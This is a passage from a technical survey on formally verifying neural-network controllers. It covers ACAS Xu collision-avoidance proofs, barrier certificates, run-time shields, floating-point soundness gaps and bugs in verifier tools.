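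Simulation is still better for estimating risk. An earlier study of the networks, which Bak and Tran cite, sampled realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. The backward search does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show how often the collisions it finds would occur in real traffic.

### What the restricted proof covers

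Because many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They halved the position and speed cells, which gave 3.7 million partitions. The search finished in 32 minutes without finding a path to collision, which proved the rounded system safe in this range. The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, so they refined the cells and found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The final separation was 498.5 feet, just inside the collision limit.

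The proof covers very few real flights. It applies to speeds of about 590 to 710 knots, while Christensen and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu standard covers ground speeds from 0 to 600 knots, so the two ranges overlap by only about 10 knots. Extending the proof to useful speeds would require different networks, because aircraft using the existing ones do collide at those speeds.

The proof covers only the rounded controller, and Bak and Tran state that its safety does not imply the safety of the original. The simplest solution is to build the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft uses the controller the proof covers. The software must use the same cells as the proof, with positions measured relative to the intruder's course. Engineers would then need to test how much the rounding reduces performance. Bak and Tran expect the reduction to be small.

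The alternative to rounding is to bound the original networks over each cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for Horizontal CAS, but this takes much more computation. Their proof applies to the networks without rounding, and it took 227 CPU-hours even though those networks were smaller than ACAS Xu's. With the same two fixed speeds, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or about 2 CPU-hours.

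A sensor error can make the aircraft appear to be in a neighbouring cell, so the search would have to keep every state in which some reading within the permitted error produces the advisory. Modelling the pilot's delay requires a record of recent advisories. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) models a three-second delay by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds.

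This delay broke the guarantee for Vertical CAS, a companion system that advises climbs and descents. Suppose the ownship is just below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. Once the ownship is above the intruder, the system switches its advice to "climb", but the pilot may then begin the descent it advised earlier. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once. They suggest the same fix for the sensor errors in Horizontal CAS, where many cells allow both strong left and strong right turns.

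To cover a turning intruder, the search would have to include every permitted turn at each step, which would make the sets larger. It would also need limits on the intruder's speed and agility. In the restricted proof, the intruder can fly at 1,200 feet per second and the ownship at 1,000. If the intruder could also turn freely at those speeds, it could chase the ownship into a collision whatever the networks advised.

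Every run begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder that takes off nearby or that the sensors detect late. Closing this gap would require adding those encounters to the starting set, though a collision may be unavoidable in some of them. Clavière and colleagues, for example, assume detection at 8,000 feet.

**Motion between checks.** Bak and Tran check the separation once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close at 2,400 feet per second. They cross the 1,000-foot diameter of the unsafe zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Preventing this would require a margin equal to the distance they close in half a second, 1,200 feet. That would increase the zone's radius from 500 to 1,700 feet and its area almost twelvefold. The networks might not keep the aircraft that far apart, and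 then the proof would fail.

A margin that depends on the relative speed in each partition would be less wasteful. Two aircraft on parallel courses at 1,100 and 1,000 feet per second need a margin of only about 50 feet. Clavière and colleagues instead bound the aircraft's positions at all instants, and criticise an earlier ACAS Xu analysis for examining only separate instants. Their model also gives the controller up to a second to compute each advisory. However, it fixes the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and keeps both aircraft at the same altitude.

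### Closed-loop verification since 2025

Later work has closed some of these gaps, but mostly for other systems. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, returned to Horizontal and Vertical CAS with a design called a Safety Net, which compares the networks with the original table at every grid point and stores each disagreement in a small correction table. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the correction table if it has an entry there, and the network otherwise. The networks alone matched the original table at 99.65 per cent of grid points for Horizontal CAS and 97.77 per cent for Vertical CAS. With the corrections, both systems match it at every grid point, and they take up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively.

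This deterministically guarantees agreement with the table, but not that the table avoids collisions. Rounding also changes the behaviour between grid points, where the original system interpolates. In the Horizontal CAS used by Christensen and colleagues, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety for equal speeds. Christensen and colleagues do not present their result as a production system. They estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

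Kresse and colleagues close two of the gaps in Bak and Tran's proof, though for simpler plants. Their controllers already round their inputs, and their analysis covers the motion between control steps. They proved that, after repairs, five cruise controllers prevent collisions with the car ahead for unlimited time if that car drives at constant speed.

In their results, one controller for a car moving in two dimensions had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the action in 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to prove the modified controller safe. The original controller may have had a rare fault that simulation missed, since simulated runs almost never visit some of these cells, or the verifier may have raised a false alarm.

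*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, presents CLIPPER, a verifier for networks without rounding that analyses the network and the plant together over several steps. They tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH competition. The property to be verified holds in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six, including an aircraft attitude control problem that took 3.5 seconds. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problem.

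These proofs use discrete time steps, so like Bak and Tran's, they leave the time between checks unverified. They also replace the plant's continuous motion with a simple step-by-step approximation, which changes the closed loop. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the 2026 competition, in which CORA proved the quadrotor safe in continuous time. Sasaki and colleagues report CORA's three proofs for vertical collision avoidance, which cover only fixed rules for the pilot's acceleration.

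*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) had already taken a different approach to Vertical CAS, building on an earlier proof of which advisories are safe in each situation. The verifier only has to check that the networks choose among those advisories, so the results cover unlimited time without an analysis of the aircraft's motion and the network together. The check found a case in which the network unsafely switches its advisory from a climb to a descent.

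## Certificates and run-time shields as alternatives to the grid

When a grid would have too many cells to search, engineers can look for a certificate instead. They can also leave the policy unverified and add a run-time shield, which relies on a simpler controller that can take over in time.

### Three conditions on one function

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

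- **Start:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
- **Unsafe:** B(x) > 0 for every x in U.
- **Step:** If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ 0 for every w in W.

Safety for unlimited time follows in three lines:

1. By the start condition, B(x₀) ≤ 0.
2. By the step condition, if B(xₜ) ≤ 0 then B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0, so B stays at or below 0 forever.
3. Every state in U has B above 0, so no xₜ lies in U.

The states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant set, defined by a formula rather than by a list of cells as in the eight-cell proof. In that example, B(x) = |x| − 2 is a certificate, and checking it takes one calculation for each of the policy's three actions.

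Distance to the unsafe set is rarely enough. Suppose a car closes on an obstacle at v metres per second from d metres away, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared. The function B = −d fails the step condition, because a car half a metre away at 10 metres per second crashes within a tenth of a second whatever it does. A better choice is the stopping distance minus the gap:

B(d, v) = v² / 16 − d

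Under full braking, the stopping distance and the gap shrink by the same amount, so B does not rise. The step condition therefore holds for any policy that brakes fully before B can become positive.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) treats motion in continuous time and replaces the step condition with a boundary condition. Wherever B = 0, the plant's motion must make B decrease, so no run can cross to the positive side. This condition covers every instant, not just the sampling times. However, the paper's definition does not include disturbances, and it does not directly fit a digital controller that holds each action until the next step.

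A related function, the Lyapunov function, decreases along every run until the system reaches its goal. Unlike a barrier certificate, it proves that the system eventually reaches that goal.

### Finding a candidate and checking it

Engineers traditionally designed certificates by hand or searched for them among polynomials. *Neural Proofs*, the 2025 overview that recommends certificates over finite abstractions, describes a loop that uses a neural network for B instead:

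1. Train the network on a finite set of states, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
2. Use a verifier to search the whole domain for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the training states and repeat. If it proves that none exists, B is a certificate.

The verifier is often an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so the candidate certificate can come from any source. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model generates the certificate, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it.

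Some methods skip the verifier. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that penalising violations at sampled states does not by itself produce a certificate. A control barrier function (CBF) is a barrier function for choosing actions, and it requires every safe state to have at least one available action that keeps the system safe. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes a recent method that replaces the solver with statistics on the training samples. The resulting function is still called a certificate, but its guarantee is only probably approximately correct.

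Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. At each training step they bound B over whole sets of states, using methods like those for bounding a policy. The training loss adds up the possible violations of the three conditions, so a loss of zero proves that all three hold. The difficult part is the boundary B = 0, which moves whenever training changes the network. To enclose it, they repeatedly split the state space and discard the pieces that provably contain no boundary point. They report that the method scales well with dimension, but the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the state space, so the number of pieces can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

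### A spacecraft docking task

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to a spacecraft that must dock with another. The state has two position and two velocity coordinates. The spacecraft must reach a small square around its target without exceeding a speed limit, which is about 0.22 metres per second when the target is 10 metres away and falls as the spacecraft approaches.

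Their certificate V combines the barrier and Lyapunov ideas. It is at most β on the starting states and at least α on the unsafe ones, where α > β. From every state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V must fall by at least ε in one step. V cannot keep falling forever on a bounded region, so the spacecraft must reach the goal, and it does so without entering an unsafe state, where V would be at least α.

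To keep the verification manageable, they used a policy with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. They ran five trials for each starting region, with a limit of 12 hours per trial:

| Method | Largest certified range of starting positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain certificate | 1 m either side of the target | One success in 25 trials over five regions |
| Certificate with fixed values on the goal and unsafe sets | 3 m | Success within the time limit |
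| Five certificates in sequence | 11 m | Just over 9 hours in total |

Fixing V on the unsafe set makes the unsafe condition true by construction, which leaves less to learn and check. For starts within 2 metres, all five trials of this version succeeded, taking two hours on average, while all five trials with a plain certificate failed. The sequence divides the journey into stages, so each controller only has to bring the spacecraft into a region that the next certificate covers.

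The original benchmark starts the spacecraft about 150 metres away, so even the largest region is small by comparison. The loop retrains the policy along with the certificate, so these results do not show that the loop can certify a finished controller. The proof covers the spacecraft only at discrete time steps.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same task, also reports trying several reachability methods, including one based on abstraction, all of which failed. At the time, this suggested that certificates could succeed on problems too hard for cell-based methods.

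### Repairing a controller on the same task

By November 2026, Kresse and colleagues had gone further on docking with a cell-based method, verifying the property from the 2024 study for three controllers that round their inputs. Their starting region was larger than the one in the 2025 ARCH competition, which no entrant had certified in full. They followed the closed loop for more than 850 steps, until every set of states had reached the goal.

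Repair and proof together took 15, 23 and 65 minutes for the three controllers. The first needed changes in five cells, although it had shown no failures in simulation. The second needed none. The third, which was visibly unsafe before repair, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

To speed up the search for safe alternatives, the tool keeps a "losing set" of regions where it has proved that no available action can keep the plant safe, and it never searches them again. For cruise control, which has two state variables, this reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one choice of actions that satisfies every repair.

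On a wider range of starting distances, the method repaired all five cruise controllers in an average of 19 seconds, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues also retrained controllers on the failures a verifier found. When they gave both methods the exact losing set, retraining changed 97 per cent of the policy's cells before the proof succeeded, while repair changed 8 per cent.

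The docking results don't show that cells are better in general, because Mandal and colleagues analysed an ordinary network rather than one that rounds its inputs. Kresse and colleagues themselves consider higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

Certificates also get harder to verify as dimension grows, because the step condition must hold over the whole region where B ≤ 0. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) enforces the conditions over the entire domain without sampling gaps, but only for up to five dimensions. Its plants are also random, so its certificates bound a probability. Even methods that avoid a grid during verification may need one for training. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* describes a method that calculates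 its training targets on a four-dimensional grid, and a full quadrotor model would require a grid with 12 dimensions.

A failed search for B also does not show whether the closed loop is unsafe, the network for B is too small, or training started from poor initial weights. A path through a graph of cells, by contrast, shows which part of the state space to examine.

### Taking the safe region from an existing proof

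For some plants, engineers already know which actions are safe, so nobody has to train a certificate. Consider a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let d be the gap, v the speed at which it closes, b the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. An acceleration a is safe for one period if the car can still stop closing in time afterwards:

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)² / (2b)

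The left side is the gap that remains after the period, and the right side is the distance the car then needs. The rule applies while the gap is still closing. For example, with v = 10, b = 8, a = 2 and T = 0.1, the gap must be at least 7.5 metres. If it is between 6.25 and 7.5 metres, the car must not accelerate this hard, but it can still avoid a collision by braking fully.

Such a rule, called a control envelope, permits many different controllers. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving envelopes safe. Its programs combine computer instructions, free choices and differential equations, and the formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state that program α can reach. Proofs about a controller that runs forever use an invariant, which plays the same role as B ≤ 0. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which covers unlimited time and the motion between decisions.

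*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, the paper that checked Vertical CAS against an earlier proof, uses envelopes of this kind. The network only has to choose a permitted action in every state of the invariant. For cruise control, proving the network safe or listing every region where it chooses a forbidden action took 47 to 300 seconds.

The Vertical CAS analysis assumes that the intruder flies level and covers eight networks, one for each previous advisory. Two passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six broke the rule in between 5,259 and 49,428 regions, and finding them all took around four to five hours per network. One of these violations is the unsafe switch from a climb to a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The analysis ignores the advisory "clear of conflict", so even the two successful proofs do not cover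 cases where a network wrongly gives no warning.

These networks have 270 neurons each, the largest that the method had verified. Many policies that use camera images are thousands of times larger.

### Filtering actions at run time

A run-time shield can apply the same rule without analysing the policy. At each step, the shield calculates which states the policy's proposed action could lead to. It allows the action only if a fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from every such state. Otherwise, the fallback acts immediately. In the car example, the fallback is full braking.

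The proof is again by induction. The plant starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, and both the allowed actions and the fallback's actions lead only to other such states. The plant therefore stays recoverable whatever the policy proposes, so the policy can be any size and can change during training. Testing only whether the next state is safe would not be enough, because the car may be safe in that state but already going too fast to stop in time.

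Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to make the test. One uses an invariant set calculated in advance, which may require a grid again. The other predicts, during operation, how the plant will move from its current state under the proposed action and then the fallback. It checks that the plant stays safe and ends in a set where it can remain. This avoids the grid because the prediction covers only states reachable from the current one. For a deterministic guarantee, the prediction must include all the disturbances in W, so simulating a single run of the fallback is not enough.

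A safe fallback must exist. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in airspace known to be empty. Braking also doesn't protect a car from a driver behind who fails to stop. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety claims for such cases often exclude unavoidable collisions that others cause.

### The price of a shield

A shield can reject safe actions because its calculation overestimates the range of states the plant could reach, or because its fallback is more limited than necessary. For example, if a car's fallback can only brake, the shield will reject an action that leaves enough room to swerve around an obstacle but not enough to stop. Each unnecessary intervention reduces performance, and checking each action takes time.

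In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and studied the best five in each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs on which it behaves unsafely. In further tests, their collision rates were 0.21 to 0.62 per cent.

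A shield reduced the collision rate to zero, but it replaced 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, many more than could have caused the few collisions seen without it. Checking every decision also made each run 31 to 40 times slower.

To reduce this delay, Corsi and colleagues use offline verification to find regions where the policy already chooses correctly, and they turn the shield off there. They first pick candidate regions with a fast sampling method, then use the network verifier Marabou to try to prove that the policy chooses correctly throughout each one. For Particle World, this proof step took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster.

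| Task | Slowdown with the shield always active | Slowdown with the shield active only where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The results for Mapless Navigation have only a probabilistic guarantee because the formal proof was skipped to save time. The paper's example of a shield rule, that the robot must not turn left when there is an obstacle on its left, covers only the next step, which is not enough for a vehicle with momentum.

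Training with the shield can reduce interventions. In experiments on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that performance improved when the policy lost reward each time the shield intervened. They also found that replacing an unsafe action with one already known to be safe worked better on average than finding the nearest safe action or limiting the policy's choices beforehand.

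### Monitors for the policy and the model

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), combine a shield with a check on the plant model. They derive two formulas, called monitors, from an envelope proved in differential dynamic logic. The controller monitor tests whether the envelope permits an action. The model monitor tests whether the model's equations allow the change in state from before the action to after it. KeYmaera X produces both monitors with a proof that they match the model. The monitors use only ordinary arithmetic, so they are fast to evaluate.

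As long as the model monitor detects no mismatch, the learning program may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that this keeps learning safe in any environment that the model describes accurately, regardless of the learning algorithm.

They tested the method on cruise control, with a simple learner that stores its scores in a table instead of a network. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states:

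| Training | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors eliminated the crashes, but the car lost track of the leader from 96 per cent of the starting states. The envelope does not prevent this, because its safety property requires only that the car never hit the leader. The simple learner is probably also a cause, since it was even worse at following steadily without monitors.

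### What holds after a monitor fires

The model monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has happened. Suppose the car in the earlier example is 7.6 metres from the leader and closing at 10 metres per second. The shield permits an acceleration of 2, which should leave a gap of 6.6 metres, just over the 6.5 metres the car then needs to brake. If the gap unexpectedly shrinks by another 2 metres during that step, the monitor detects the mismatch, but the car is already 4.6 metres from the leader and cannot avoid a collision.

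The guarantee therefore covers only the steps up to the last one that passed the check. After that, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the learner try any action, including ones that the envelope forbids, since the proof behind the envelope no longer applies. In their tests, a random disturbance shrank the gap by 2 units in 5 per cent of steps. Policies trained with monitors crashed from between three and seven starting states, compared with more than 10,500 for ordinary policies. When the disturbance occurred in half of all steps, the number for monitored policies rose to 41, or 34 if the learner earned a reward for returning to states that the model describes. These are good test results, but they do not guarantee safety.

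To keep a guarantee after the monitor fires, engineers need a second, wider disturbance set for which they have proved the fallback safe. The monitor fires when the plant leaves the narrow set, and the shield must always leave enough room for the fallback to succeed under the wide one. In the example, allowing for one unexpected jump of 2 metres means the car may accelerate only when the gap is at least 9.5 metres, instead of 7.5. If a jump could occur at each of the roughly 13 steps the car needs to brake, the extra margin would have to exceed 26 metres. The wide set therefore brings back the large safety margins that come with a large W, although the policy does not have to account for the wide set when choosing actions within the permitted region.

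*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses environments that no single model describes well. Its method creates several models, each with its own safety proof, and selects an accurate one during operation. This helps when the plant changes from one known situation to another, such as when a car moves from a dry road to a wet one, although the change may still be too sudden for the car to recover.

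Some later methods depend more on an accurate model. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that its approach, unlike Fulton and Platzer's, does not use both monitors. Without a model monitor, the shield would keep using the model's equations to approve actions even after the plant stopped following them.

### Comparison with the grid

| | Grid of cells | Certificate | Shield with a fallback |
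|---|---|---|---|
| **Main limit on size** | Number of cells | Finding B and checking it over its whole domain | Proving that the fallback can recover |
| **Size of the policy** | Limited, unless each cell has one action | Limited by the network verifier | Unlimited |
| **Properties** | Safety, and history-dependent rules with an added monitor | Safety or reaching a goal, with different conditions for each | Mainly safety; progress needs a separate argument |
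| **When the proof fails** | A path to examine, possibly spurious | Usually no explanation | The shield blocks too much, or no fallback exists |
| **Extra assumptions** | None at run time beyond the model | None at run time beyond the model | Accurate state measurements and a switch that acts in time |

Certificates and shields depend on f and W just as the grid does.

Many tools that follow sets of states forward can cover only short time horizons. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation limits closed-loop reachability tools to a few seconds in practice, too short for a flight of several hours. This limit is sometimes given as a reason to prefer proofs in logic, but it does not apply to methods that find an invariant set. The proofs for Horizontal CAS and the repaired cruise controllers both use cells and cover unlimited time.

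The methods also work well together. A shield only has to distinguish recoverable states from unrecoverable ones, which often takes far fewer variables than the policy uses. For the car, the gap and the closing speed are enough, even if the policy uses camera images. A two-dimensional grid can store the recoverable states, and a sound check on that grid applies to any policy behind the shield. The shield still relies on a sensor to measure the gap, and if the sensor can overstate it by half a metre, the shield must require a measured gap of 8 metres before it allows the car to accelerate.

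## From the verified model to the running machine

Most of the proofs so far treat the policy as an exact function of real numbers that always acts on time and never changes. The machine runs a program that rounds most of its results, sometimes acts late, and may later be updated. A proof covers this program only if it allows for these differences.

### When the order of addition matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format, called double precision, keeps 53 of them. It can represent 2⁵³ exactly, but the next number it can represent is 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that rounds downwards therefore calculates:

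(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Each neuron in a policy adds up many products, so its output can depend on the order of the additions. A graphics processor splits a sum among parallel units, and the order may change with the software library or the number of inputs processed together, or even from one run to the next. The resulting differences in output are usually tiny, but they can change the action when two actions have almost equal scores.

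Rounding can also remove a property of the exact formula. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks apply to each neuron's sum, never decreases as x grows when computed exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

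Floating-point rounding also affects controllers that take one action per cell. Suppose the cells are 0.1 wide and the program finds the cell number by dividing x by 0.1 and rounding down. For x = 0.3 the exact answer is 3, but double precision gives 2.9999999999999996, so the program chooses cell 2. A proof can treat the rounding error as a very small sensor error.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

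*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce, given its precision, hardware and order of operations.

Many verifiers round their own calculations outwards, which gives them theoretical soundness but not practical soundness. If a verifier adds the three numbers above in the second order, every step is exact and its lower and upper bounds are both 1, but a deployed program that adds them in the first order outputs 0.

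Their theorem generalises this example. If the deployed program may add numbers in any order, then for some numbers and some order of addition in the verifier, interval bounds miss a possible output. This holds for every fixed rounding mode, and more precise methods have the same weakness. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not solve the problem.

They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on image classifiers they had modified to behave differently when the precision or order of addition changed. All ten configurations missed the changed behaviour under a different precision and under the hardest change of order, although that order never occurred in the eight software and hardware settings they tried. Changing only the number of images processed together sometimes changed a network's behaviour. On one graphics processor, a modified network classified 98 per cent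 of images correctly in groups of ten but almost none one at a time.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to expose the gap, so their results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to ordinary networks for which a verifier's claim was false, but they had to search close to the limit of what the verifier would accept.

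Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a formally verified tool issued false guarantees for three ordinarily trained image classifiers. The tool's proof of correctness assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic. In single precision, the false guarantees concerned image changes of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in total size. A search of the test images found none for changes as large as those in standard tests, which were at least 0.14. In 16-bit arithmetic, false guarantees appeared for changes of 0.0004 to 0.009.

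Rounding is unlikely to make a controller unsafe if its proof has a comfortable margin. A deterministic guarantee still needs a bound on the rounding error, because the proof must also cover borderline states.

### Remedies and their costs

If the program always adds in one known order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier can follow exactly the same steps. Szász and colleagues show that the verifier's interval bounds are then valid for the program. Fixing the order sacrifices some of the speed of parallel hardware, and a new library or chip may invalidate the proof.

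The verifier also needs details that ONNX, a common file format for networks, does not record. It could analyse the deployed code instead, but the tools for this are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11 per cent of the programs and wrong ones for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

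Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. It stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/65,536, so sums are exact in any order unless a total overflows by growing too large to store. Rounding after a multiplication adds an error of at most one unit. However, very small weights lose precision, and converting a trained network to fixed point creates a new network, which may perform worse and needs its own proof.

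A third remedy is to add a margin for rounding to every bound. This works even when the order is unknown. If a neuron adds n products p₁, …, pₙ, then in any order, and without overflow or underflow, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about:

n × u × (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 256 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.0015 in single precision and 3 × 10⁻¹² in double precision. The verifier carries these errors through the later layers and enlarges A(C) to include every action they could cause.

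Murray measured how many guarantees image classifiers lose with such a margin. In double precision, the method lost none. In single precision, the share of test images with both a correct answer and a guarantee fell only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent for handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, it fell from 36 to 17 per cent. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised that figure to 28 per cent. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not guarantee any image. The method also does not cover the specialised operations of many AI chips, which combine several steps before rounding.

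Engineers can avoid analysing the arithmetic if the controller receives only the cell as input. It then has finitely many inputs, so they can run the deployed program on every one, using the machine's own hardware, and build the graph from the recorded actions. At 10,000 decisions per second, 10 million cells take 17 minutes, but 10¹² cells take over three years.

Without cells, the method only works for very small functions. A single 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, few enough for Manino and colleagues to establish the right answers for some of their smallest programs by brute force. Checking every combination of two such numbers would take 585 years at a billion per second.

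Running each input once is enough only if the program always gives the same answer to the same input. If the order of addition can vary between runs, engineers can store the recorded actions in a table and use it in place of the network, provided the table fits in memory.

### Faults in the verifier

A sound method can still give wrong verdicts if the program that implements it has a bug. In the 2026 neural-network verification competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools. The organisers count invalid or missing counterexamples as incorrect, as well as false "safe" verdicts. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and solved 3,164 questions. The tool with the most incorrect results had 955, which mostly reflects how early it was in its development. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

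Rounding makes some of these errors hard to judge, because an input very close to the boundary may violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The organisers therefore test every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, they do not penalise the tool that reported it, but they do not use it to overturn another tool's "safe" verdict.

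In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that standard searches do not find. A "safe" verdict is wrong wherever a counterexample exists, so the benchmark can detect false verdicts without relying on other tools. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, three of the four verifiers they examined.

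For one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each had a mode that wrongly passed all nine questions. Both tools used the same library, which mishandled one type of layer. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that their result is correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of each "safe" verdict for a separate program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to verify directly, but with this approach people need to verify only the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says this helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and offers strong guarantees of its own.

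For a ReLU network, the proof splits on the signs of the neurons' inputs, as branch-and-bound does, which makes every equation within a case linear. Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and suppose the verifier reports that y can never reach 0.5. Let a and b be the outputs of the two neurons. When x is positive, the equations are:

y − a + b = 0, a − x = 0, b − x = 0

The proof for this case consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and −1. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives y = 0 and rules out y ≥ 0.5. It does the same for negative x. The checker only has to multiply and add, even if the verifier searched for a long time to find the cases and multipliers.

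*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes such proofs in a standard format that an independent checker called Carcara can read. Carcara is not formally verified, but it uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than the verifier. More than 99 per cent of the proofs were valid. In one case PICID wrongly reported "safe", but its proof contained a gap at the steps it could not justify, so anyone who accepts only complete proofs would have rejected the verdict.

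Checkable proofs take a long time to produce and check. On 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, PICID used 16 processor cores and up to 90 minutes per question, and it reported "safe" for 110. Checking a proof took 17 minutes on average. Carcara fully confirmed 98 proofs, found a gap in one, and ran out of time or memory on 11. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 of its ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes each, but it did not produce such proofs.

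PICID's proofs also do not cover its first stage, which turns the network and the property into equations. A formally verified checker exists, but Isac and colleagues note that it handles only small networks because it lacks support for basic optimisations.

Other researchers are trying to make the proofs smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof does not use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simpler network and proving that this network over-approximates the original.

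Researchers can also verify part of the verifier itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the component of the VERAPAK verifier that divides up the input space. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that analyse each piece. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal.

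A closed-loop guarantee also depends on the plant's transitions and the graph search, which proofs about the network do not cover. To check a search that produces an invariant set, a second program only has to confirm that the set contains every starting cell and no unsafe cell, and that every transition from a cell in the set stays in the set. For the eight-cell example, this takes eight short calculations. A second program that shares no code with the first can also recalculate the transitions.

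### Late steps and old readings

The eight-cell proof assumes that the policy reads the current state and acts at every step. In a real machine, the policy's program may share a processor with other tasks and finish late. When it does, the motor typically keeps applying the previous action.

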